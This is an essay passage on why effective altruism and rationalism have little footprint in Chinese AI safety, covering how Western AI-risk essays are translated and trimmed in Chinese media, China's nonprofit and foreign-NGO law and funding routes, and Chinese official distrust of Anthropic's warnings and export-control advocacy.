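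The LessWrong user Lao Mein thought the movements shouldn't try to export themselves at all. Lao Mein (2023), in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, looked through the Chinese forums on EA, rationalism and AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who posted largely in English and repeated Western ideas. Lao Mein wrote that Chinese effective altruists had been building the field for more than five years, "and I see no field". Lao Mein knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything personally.

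Lao Mein argued that importing EA, AI safety and rationalism to China as a set was "both unnecessary and detrimental". Colleagues didn't find the danger from AI strange. They usually said that it sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, then went back to what they were doing. Altruism did put people off, and Lao Mein said most Chinese people consider it naive. Lao Mein also begged readers never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which has brought many Westerners to LessWrong.

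Lao Mein proposed hiring people instead, arguing that ten graduates in Shanghai with paid jobs in alignment would do more for the field than ten expatriates in Beijing promoting it.

Several people with Chinese backgrounds replied, and they disagreed with one another. One, who had left China by 2015, knew many young people who wanted to do good, and had given an interview about AI safety to the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* that got over 100,000 views and only positive comments on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. Another said that a team of about ten had been doing all the work in China and badly needed help, and that the fan fiction divides English readers just as sharply. A third agreed that EA's stranger interests, such as uploading minds to computers, put Chinese people off, but found that a plain appeal to the survival of the species works. Someone else objected, correctly,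 that Lao Mein had given almost no evidence.

Lao Mein's view of altruism is one person's impression, and the typical attendance of 50 people at the anonymous project's events is weak evidence against it. The advice to separate AI safety from EA is better supported, because people can fear an AI that might kill everyone without caring about strangers. If Chinese organisers have followed that advice, part of EA's absence from Chinese AI safety is deliberate.

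LessWrong also has competition for the sort of reader it attracts. *First, Dig the Latrines* compares it with the Industrial Party, a Chinese online community (not a political party) whose members like to rethink technology and politics from first principles. The community recruits through *The Morning Star of Lingao*, a collectively written novel about 500 modern Chinese people who travel back in time.

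### What Chinese readers get

Volunteers have translated a good deal, but some of the best-organised work has little to do with AI risk. *Thoughts Memo 汉化组翻译合集* (L-M-Sherlock, 2022) collects the output of a translation group called Thoughts Memo. Its headings cover memory, sleep, note-taking, language learning and the faults of schools. Many rationalists enjoy these subjects, but they don't teach readers about loss of control of AI. The newer projects, such as Babel, which dates from 2026, came too late to influence how the main Chinese labs were set up.

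Far more people come across the Western arguments in Chinese technology media. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Calvin Duff collected 61 mainland sources, from news articles to forum threads, that discuss four recent American essays.

| Essay | What it is about | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | Keeping America ahead with a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
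| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues) | How states might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A race to superintelligence between the United States and China | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Dario Amodei) | The main risks from powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

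*AI 2027* was written largely by people close to the rationalist movement, including Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist blogger. It has reached about a million Chinese readers, mostly in summary, without any Chinese rationalist organisation to promote it.

Most of the coverage was respectful. In 85% of the sources, the writer took no position on the essay, and AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, which may be a little generous, because a neutral summary of a frightening forecast is also an easy way to get clicks.

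*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found more mixed reactions in nine items from the first days after AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Some Zhihu users dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction", and many objected to its hostile picture of China.

Much of the coverage leaves out the competition between the United States and China, though it is central to all four essays. Only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* that didn't mention China.

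Writers and editors probably make these cuts themselves. A general order from the state seems unlikely, because all four originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China and some Chinese sources do discuss the passages on China. AI Frontiers adds that readers may find the technology more interesting than the geopolitics. Translators are similarly cautious on other subjects. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* describes one who changed "inside the Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites, to "inside the Great Wall".

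The cuts to Amodei's essay leave its warning about AI largely intact. *AI 2027* loses more, because in its story the race between the US and China makes both countries cut corners on safety. Readers of AI Era's timeline learn that AI may take over in 2027 but not why anyone would keep building it. Some editors also cut discussion of the danger itself. One user of the video site Bilibili posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two *AI 2027* authors, which left out the sections on misalignment and China.

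### What language can still explain

Researchers at Chinese labs read papers in English every day, and some read much else in English. *america against china against america* quotes a Chinese tech worker who, when the writer and other visitors asked about a normal day, said, "I wake up and I check Twitter." Asked about AI safety, the same worker said, "We don't think about risks at all." H, the LessWrong regular, shows that such people can find the rationalists if they want to.

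AI has also made it much easier to read across languages. In a comment on *The Unofficial Rationality A-Z Anki Deck*, a native Chinese speaker describes asking ChatGPT to summarize English articles in Chinese. The early study of *AI 2027* found a complete Chinese translation by Google's Gemini, but only 105 people had looked at it. A Zhihu thread on the forecast had over 155,000 views, and its users seem to have read the English original.

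Other Western ideas reached China's tech industry easily. Asterisk's *How does the paideía of the Chinese tech elite differ* describes how eagerly Chinese publishers translate books from Silicon Valley. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, regularly recommends Peter Thiel's *Zero to One*. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot says that *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, shaped his thinking about language models. Thiel had early ties to the rationalists, but Chinese founders admire him for his advice on building a monopoly.

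Germany had the largest EA community outside the English-speaking world when almost nothing about longtermism existed in German. Germany is closer to Britain than China is in culture and politics, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a movement can grow among people who read its main texts in a foreign language.

A lack of Chinese texts therefore can't be the main reason so few lab engineers are effective altruists. It probably matters more for people who read little English, such as some officials, investors and older managers, who depend on Chinese media and miss whatever those media leave out.

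For the engineers, language still makes it harder to join in. EA spreads mainly through personal contact, and news of jobs and opportunities gets around on hikes and at house parties. Letian Wang, who has spent about half a lifetime in the West, still finds that contact hard. In Wang's experience, many effective altruists are argumentative and prefer talking to listening. A non-native speaker can miss a whole sentence while trying to remember what one uncommon word means.

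People who easily read alignment papers may never have such conversations. Translated essays are a poor substitute for friendships like Karnofsky's with his housemates who worked at OpenAI. The students at NYU Shanghai spoke good English and held a weekly discussion, but their group still closed, largely because it couldn't get official approval.

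## Nonprofit law, foreign money and the missing patrons

Lao Mein's plan to pay ten Shanghai graduates to work on alignment had a legal problem. Since 2017, Chinese law has barred foreign nonprofits from paying people in mainland China to carry out their projects without first registering with the police. It also bars people from knowingly taking such money. Chinese donors could have paid instead, but there is no public record of a Chinese technology billionaire funding independent research on AI risk.

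### How a small American group gets paid

Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and describes the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He was struck that China lacks a nonprofit sector like America's. An American with an odd idea can set up a nonprofit without the government's approval of the idea, and then only has to "convince one wealthy patron". Labenz credits this freedom with America's entire AI safety community, which a few philanthropists kept going when it was still on the fringe.

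The patrons now have a great deal of money. According to the regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants averaging about $1.8 million, and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expects to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

An American group needs the Internal Revenue Service to recognise it as a charity if it wants its donors to get a tax deduction. Recognition can take months, and charities may not campaign for political candidates. New groups often avoid the wait by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant for them, runs their payroll and keeps a fee. Neither route requires an official to judge whether AI risk is worth studying.

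However, a few donors do judge that. Coefficient Giving gave far more in 2025 than the other two funders together, and GiveWell names Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, as its largest donor. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down has few other funders of similar size to try.

Sending money abroad is harder. An American foundation that wants to support a foreign group usually has to establish that the group is equivalent to an American charity, or supervise how it spends the grant. *Nonprofit Law in China* (2025), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), collects the Chinese rules a foundation needs for this purpose. A grant from Berkeley to Beijing therefore involves American paperwork in addition to anything Chinese law requires.

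### The police and the foreign nonprofit

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations, which took effect on 1 January 2017, covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland. NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law* lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the law's principal drafter. Under the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's English translation, *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018), these organisations have two ways to operate.

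The first is to open an office. The nonprofit must have been active abroad for more than two years and must find a professional supervisory unit, a state-approved body that sponsors the office, before it can register. Once the unit agrees, the nonprofit has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide. After that, the unit must approve the office's plan for projects and spending every year.

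The second is a temporary activity, which can last up to a year. The nonprofit needs a Chinese partner, which must be a state body, a Party-backed "people's organisation", a public institution such as a university, or a registered Chinese nonprofit. The partner obtains any other approvals, files the papers with the police 15 days before the activity starts, and receives the money in its own bank account.

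Article 9 bars foreign nonprofits from doing anything in the mainland outside these two channels, or funding anyone else to do it, openly or covertly. The police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. The same penalties apply to Chinese people and organisations that knowingly cooperate.

Some other rules would be especially awkward for EA. Foreign nonprofits may not recruit members or solicit donations in the mainland, which is much of what Giving What We Can does elsewhere. They also may not engage in or fund political activities, which is punishable by up to 15 days' detention. The law doesn't define "political", so a think tank that wanted governments to slow AI down would have reason to worry.

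The hardest step in registering a foreign NGO is usually finding a supervisory unit. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the law is vague about what these units must do and by when, and that officials fear being held liable for the NGOs' activities. The German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People* adds that officials gain nothing by agreeing to supervise an NGO, and reports that registration takes six to twelve months in practice.

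ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022) calls the law's vagueness "a feature, not a bug". It lets local officials keep foreign NGOs out of whole subjects without a written ban from Beijing.

### Which foreign groups got in

Foreign nonprofits registered 291 new offices in China in 2017, 127 in 2018, 82 in 2019 and 49 in 2020, according to ChinaFile. China had 678 such offices at the end of 2022, 155 of them belonging to American nonprofits, according to China Development Brief's *Foreign NGOs in 2022*. By March 2026 it had 728, after 62 new registrations in 2025, the most in five years. Estimates of the number of foreign nonprofits in China before the law ranged from 1,000 to 6,000, though most were unregistered.

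The mix has changed as well.

| When | Groups counted | Main fields | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Foreign nonprofits in China, before the law | Environment 19%, health and HIV 16.3%, education 12.2% | German Marshall Fund |
| The law's first year | About 220 registered offices | Economics 45.7% (101 offices) | China Development Brief |
| 2021 | Offices registered that year | Trade and industry associations, nearly 80% | ChinaFile |
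| End of 2022 | 678 registered offices | Economic development first, then education, disaster relief, health care and environment | China Development Brief |

These counts don't match exactly. The German Marshall Fund, for instance, ranks the environment seventh in 2022, while China Development Brief ranks it fifth. Many offices work in several fields, and ChinaFile calls its own sorting "more art than science". But in all of the counts, business groups have done best under the law.

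Temporary activities are much more common, with 6,265 filings between 2017 and 2024, about half of them for education. Article 53 also exempts foreign universities and science and engineering institutes that work with their Chinese counterparts, and puts them under separate state rules. So the University of California, Berkeley, can work with Tsinghua more easily than a nonprofit based in Berkeley can.

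Parts of Shanghai have recently become more welcoming to foreign groups. Since January 2025 the Pudong district has helped foreign economic and technology groups find a supervisory unit. Since January 2026 the authorities in Lin-gang, part of Pudong, have been able to act as the unit themselves. Lin-gang also offers subsidies and easier access to the foreign internet for research. An AI safety institute might well qualify as a technology group, but the offer came years after DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded.

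### Chinese charities and the Party

A Chinese group funded only by Chinese money can ignore the overseas law. *A Decade of Change and the Road Ahead* (Guan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts 865,000 nonprofits in China at the end of 2025, about 60% of the American number. Since China has about four times as many people, that is roughly one-seventh as many per person. Labenz's impression was that most of them provide services for an obvious social problem, and that their donors are just as conventional.

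A rich founder who wanted to pay for research on AI risk could do so legally under China's Charity Law. The legislature passed the law in 2016 and amended it in December 2023, with effect from September 2024. The NPC Standing Committee's *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China (2023 Amendment)* (2023) includes the promotion of science and the prevention of "public hazards" among its charitable purposes. A new charity can raise money from its founders, board and members from the day it registers, and after a year it can apply to raise money from the public. Donors may also give directly to beneficiaries.

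According to China Development Brief's *Key points of China's Amended Charity Law*, the amendment made some things simpler, including official recognition as a charity. It also added a sentence placing charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Charities must report every year on their cooperation with foreigners.

Registration is a bigger obstacle than the Charity Law. A Chinese nonprofit can be a membership association, a service organisation (the usual form for a private research institute) or a foundation. Each normally needs a sponsor, much as a foreign office does, before the civil affairs authorities will register it. Song's *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a briefing for nonprofits in Sichuan, lists vetting the group's founding, Party work and dealings with foreigners among the sponsor's duties. A membership association also needs at least 50 individual or 30 institutional members.

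A 2018 draft regulation would have let science and technology associations register without a separate sponsor, as some local governments had already allowed in pilot schemes. But ICNL reports that the draft has been missing from the ministry's yearly legislative agendas since 2024, including the one issued in June 2026. When the government revised the registration rules in March 2026, the changes announced in Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) dealt with mergers and closures.

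Registered groups also have to accommodate the Party. In August 2016 the Party and the government ordered Party committees to achieve "effective cover" of all nongovernmental organisations (Taipei Times, 2016). Since January 2026, the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025) has required associations to report on their Party organisation and its work at their annual inspection. The CECC, an American congressional commission, read the charters of 27 Chinese groups and found that 24 required loyalty to the Party (*UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*). All 27 had made submissions to a United Nations review of China's human rights record, so they were probably closer to the state than most groups.

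A Party committee could allow researchers to test whether a language model lies, but it would make it harder to publish a report saying that a state laboratory had been reckless. American AI safety nonprofits regularly publish such criticism of American labs.

Groups that don't register face a growing risk. *Measures to Ban Illegal Social Organizations Issued* (Luo, 2025) describes rules, in force since May 2025, under which any unregistered group operating as a nonprofit is illegal. A 2021 notice directed companies, banks and internet platforms not to deal with such groups.

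### One grant in two cities

Suppose three researchers want to spend a year studying whether AI systems deceive their users, and a foundation in London offers them $300,000.

In Berkeley, they would probably go through these steps:

1. They find a fiscal sponsor, which checks that the project fits its charitable purpose.
2. The foundation signs an agreement with the sponsor and wires the money.
3. The sponsor keeps a fee. At 8% that is $24,000, which leaves $92,000 per person for pay, payroll taxes and computing.
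4. The sponsor puts the three on its payroll.

All this might take a month or two. If one of the three is a foreigner, getting a work visa could easily take longer than everything else.

The grant is worth about 2.1 million yuan in Beijing. If the foundation wired it directly to the researchers, both sides would break the law, but they have five legal alternatives.

| Route | Approvals before anyone gets paid | Can the London grant pay for it? |
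| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation opens a Beijing office and hires them | A supervisory unit's consent, police registration, an approved yearly plan | Yes |
| A university hosts the project as a temporary activity | The university's own approvals, a police filing 15 days ahead | Yes, for up to a year per filing |
| The three register their own nonprofit | Usually a sponsor's consent, then civil affairs registration, then often official approval for the foreign gift | Yes, if the foundation also has an office or files a temporary activity |
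| The three start a company | Ordinary business registration | No |
| The three take jobs at a state laboratory | The laboratory's decision to hire them | They don't need it |

Opening an office makes no sense for a grant of this size. Registration would take six to twelve months. Give2Asia, an American organisation that passes donations to China, already has an office there and still needs three to four months to get each grant approved. At that pace the researchers would wait nine to sixteen months for their first pay, and the foundation would also be paying for premises, a chief representative and yearly audits.

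Their own nonprofit would give them the most independence, but foreign money could still get them into trouble. The German Marshall Fund reports that police have confiscated foreign grants to Chinese nonprofits. One large Chinese environmental foundation argues that the overseas NGO law doesn't apply when the foreign donor has no activities in China, and in early 2024 it asked for a Charity Law clause confirming this.

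A company is the quickest option to set up, and ICNL says many Chinese groups that are nonprofits in spirit have registered as businesses. Concordia AI, which calls itself a social enterprise, shows that an organisation devoted to AI safety can last in Beijing. But the overseas law cuts businesses off from foreign charitable money, so the three would need Chinese donors, investors or paying customers. Those customers would more likely be labs that want their models tested than people who question whether the labs should exist.

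That leaves the university as the best place for the London grant. A professor has to want the project, and the university has to accept responsibility for it. The police can order it to stop if they decide it is political or harms national interests. If all goes well, the three can start within a few months. But they work for the professor, who can change the subject, and the university has to file again after a year. A state laboratory would offer them steadier pay and more computing power, but even less say over what they study.

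The researchers could also leave China. Guan and colleagues note that some foreign nonprofits have been moving regional work to Singapore, and three people with good English and an offer of $300,000 could move there too.

### Where Chinese fortunes go

Chinese founders are generous donors, and a lot of their money goes to science. Wang Xing of Meituan transferred shares worth about $2.3 billion to a foundation for education and research in 2021. Tencent promised 10 billion yuan over ten years to basic science in 2022, and Lei Jun of Xiaomi gave 1.3 billion yuan to Wuhan University in 2023. The China Association of Social Security's list of the ten biggest charity events of 2025 (*2025 年中国慈善领域十大事件*) includes the approval of two research universities set up by charitable foundations, with fortunes made in car glass and computer chips. Guan and colleagues add that wealthy families, especially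 the younger generation, are interested in climate change, education and biodiversity.

Chinese donors will pay for research that may take decades to be useful, but they mostly fund universities and established scientists. The early Western money for AI risk went instead to people like Yudkowsky, who had no degree.

One likely reason is that a Chinese technology fortune depends on the government's goodwill. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18 billion yuan, and Wang Xing made his gift while they were investigating Meituan. A founder in that position has good reason to choose a cause that no official could object to. AI risk would have looked eccentric at best in 2016, but by July 2026 it may have become such a cause, since Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against loss of control in a speech that Labenz quotes.

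Nobody was trying to persuade these founders, either. China had nothing like the essays and the conference that drew in Tallinn and Thiel, and the people best placed to start something similar were following Todd's advice to go slowly. The anonymous team on Manifund courts wealthy Chinese donors, but not for AI safety.

Chance may also partly explain the lack of Chinese patrons. Only a few very rich people in America, such as Moskovitz, Thiel and Bankman-Fried, put large sums into the movements or the labs close to them. The United States has about twice as many billionaires as mainland China. If billionaires in both countries were equally likely to become patrons, three in America would imply an average of 1.5 in China and a 22% chance of none. The absence of Chinese patrons is therefore weak evidence about Chinese values.

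Liang Wenfeng, who seems to be the Chinese founder most committed to AGI, has spent his money on building it. If the transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting is accurate, he put about 20 billion yuan into one funding round, enough to pay for more than 9,000 groups like the one in the example for a year.

### Institutes and employees

None of these rules stops a company from hiring whom it likes. Alibaba could hire ten effective altruists as alignment researchers without a supervisory unit's approval. DeepMind and Anthropic were companies from the start. Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind, and the overseas law doesn't cover investors, so a foreigner with the same worries could have invested in a young Chinese lab. That has since become harder for Americans, because Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 prohibit some American investments in Chinese AI companies and require investors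 to report others.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well either. LessWrong and Giving What We Can both started in 2009, and for the next seven years foreign nonprofits worked in China in a legal grey area, where officials largely tolerated them. The two movements made little use of this, mainly because they were still tiny. The law may have mattered more afterwards. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came less than three months after the police took charge of foreign nonprofits in China. The movements became able to pay for institutes abroad at about the time it became very difficult to fund them in China.

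Nonprofit law may still have indirectly influenced who works at the labs. In the West, people move between nonprofits and labs, as Toner and Karnofsky did. A Chinese graduate who wonders about AI risk has few places to spend a year studying it before taking a job at Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Universities have partly filled the gap, and Labenz found that they produce most of China's AI safety research. But they select for more conventional people. Professors in both countries have usually advanced step by step and try not to seem too strange, whereas the Americans who first raised the alarm about AI didn't much mind seeming strange. The law's largest effect on the labs may be that their future engineers learn about AI safety from academics who have little reason to pass on the rest of what effective altruists and rationalists believe.

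A university can provide an institute as well as a professor. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. The hub's founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

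## Distrust of American warnings about AI

Speakers at the Tsinghua hub were happy to name a Berkeley institute as a model, but Chinese officials and state media are much warier of the best-known American warnings about AI. They suspect that the warnings are part of an effort to contain China, meaning to stop it from catching up with the United States. Their suspicion amounts to this argument:

1. The Americans who warn of an AI catastrophe also want to deny China advanced chips and models.
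2. The United States is ahead, so a slowdown would freeze its lead.
3. The warnings therefore help to contain China.
4. So China has no reason to heed them.

### Anthropic's record on China

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from Anthropic. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay defending export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China, and soon afterwards discussed with ChinaTalk how to update them.

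Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it also cut off companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra (2025), who represented Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, said no other leading AI company had gone so far. Chhabra also called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

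Amodei has also called the Chinese government "autocratic" and said it runs "a high-tech surveillance state", in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). The essay names AI companies, including his own, as the next tier of risk.

In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not "make it easier for the CCP to catch up". In July the company again urged tighter export controls (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI and asked Washington to keep chips from China. He told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

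In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism and rationalism, gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its researchers were early advocates of controls on chipmaking equipment.

But the movements are divided over racing China. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised American chip policy for failing to win the race. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this criticism was a "surprisingly common mistake from the AI safety community". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises Amodei for treating China's government as a reason to help America build powerful AI first.

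The first premise is therefore true of some very prominent people but not in general. Many of the officials who restrict chips don't believe the warnings. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September 2026, yet his government tightened the chip rules again in November. Washington evidently doesn't need effective altruists to give it a reason to contain China, though their ideas may have helped earlier. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a speaker who says the Biden administration restricted chips because it wrongly thought AGI was imminent.

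### Who gains from a slowdown

The second premise depends on who slows down. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead, measured in progress at today's speed, and then slow to half speed for a year.

| What Chinese labs do | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue at full speed | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Also slow to half speed | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
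| Slow to a quarter, for lack of chips | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months |

American critics of the slowdown fear that it would help China catch up. Leavy (2026) makes this charge in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump said that slowing down could let China eclipse the United States. A slowdown that also bound China would instead freeze the current ranking, and a country in second place has an obvious reason to dislike that, even if nobody designed it as a trap.

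Amodei is aiming for something like the third. In his three-step plan, outside evaluators get permanent access to AI companies, companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that this would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he also expects his proposed restrictions, if America carries them out well, to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

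The restrictions could well have a large effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate cited by Anthropic that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. In his essay, Amodei asks Washington to crack down on that route too.

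In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist Scott Alexander argues that safety measures affect the race with China so little that "even the sign is uncertain". That may be true of ordinary safety rules, but a deliberate slowdown combined with tighter chip controls is a much bigger intervention.

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Global Times interviewed, thinks Amodei contradicts himself by wanting both China's cooperation and a bigger lead over it. The two aims are compatible from an American point of view, because a country with a bigger lead can use more of it to work on safety. But China would be agreeing to a plan that leaves it further behind, and Amodei offers it little in return except a lower risk of catastrophe, which China would get only if it believed the warning.

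So the second premise is roughly true of Amodei's whole plan, but not of a slowdown by itself. With that qualification, the argument holds through step 3. Step 4 doesn't follow, because a warning can serve a rival's interests and still be correct. Amodei's hawkishness isn't good evidence that he is insincere, either. Anyone who honestly expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful and distrusted the Chinese government would probably want both more caution and fewer chips in China.

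Some critics also suspect a financial motive. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that companies gain from making AI sound dangerous. A company whose product might decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", he argued, which raises its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business.

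Many Americans agree with them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. This is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't reduce the danger. Liu himself said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

### How Anthropic became a villain

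Chinese programmers like Anthropic's products. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes start-ups and researchers who go to great trouble to use Claude, which many of them consider the best AI assistant.

Anthropic's conduct has been less popular. Yao Shunyu, a physicist (not the researcher of the same name who moved from OpenAI to Tencent), left the company for Google DeepMind after less than a year. In a blog post, Yao objected to Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies and its description of China as an "adversarial nation". asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric* calls this the key reason for leaving, though Yao may have had others.

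On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Chinese commentators mostly saw the accusation as hypocritical. A column on the news site Guancha said that Anthropic had trained its own models on text scraped from the internet without permission, and now described other people's copying as a foreign attack.

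The technology site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic was invoking the Chinese threat to win a dispute with the American defence secretary. On the day of the accusation, he had summoned the company to demand that it drop its limits on military use of Claude. If Anthropic was lobbying, it failed, since Trump barred it from federal contracts within days.

Anthropic also said it could identify individual researchers at Chinese labs from records of how they used Claude. The Guancha column called this the most powerful advertisement yet for open-source AI, because people who run a model on their own computers don't send anyone such records. Distrust of Anthropic gave Chinese developers another argument for releasing open models, which many people who worry about AI risk consider dangerous because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

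In May, Liang and Hu (2026), two writers for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, attacked Anthropic's policy paper in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. In July, the Chinese industry ministry warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identities abroad without their consent. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, combined these complaints and asked how a company "convinced that it was saving humanity" had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

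This is mostly evidence about the press. No survey shows how many engineers resent Anthropic or how many use Claude every day, and some may do both.

### The reaction of September 2026

Chinese state media already distrusted American warnings about AI before Amodei called for a slowdown. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that by 10 September, Yuyuan Tantian had warned that talks on AI safety could become another way to contain China. Thorbecke attributes this fear to Washington's earlier use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

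Amodei's essay appeared two days later, on a Saturday. On Monday a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). Global Times counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei as crediting China with "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) gives the full sentence, which calls China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities" and so compares it only with other autocracies.

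Western coverage made the reaction look more official than it was. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony". But according to Global Times, the ministry was replying to American accusations about distillation, days before the essay came out. The only official in these reports who responded directly to Amodei was Guo, who criticised the hostility but did not deny the danger.

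Chinese leaders were more willing than Trump to admit that AI could be dangerous. Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, while objecting to countries that stretch national security too far. The state security minister published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's. In the same week, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), China issued new safety guidance that covers recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. But Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

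Amodei's choice of words probably made this distrust worse, though softer language would have left the chip controls in place. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", but governments often negotiate with countries that insult them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

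### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments would also speed up work on communication in military crises. These terms come from the American side, and Beijing didn't comment at first, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

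According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general. A hotline about "super intelligence" could therefore deal with quite ordinary software, so despite the dialogue's name, the presidents had not clearly taken up one of the movements' central worries.

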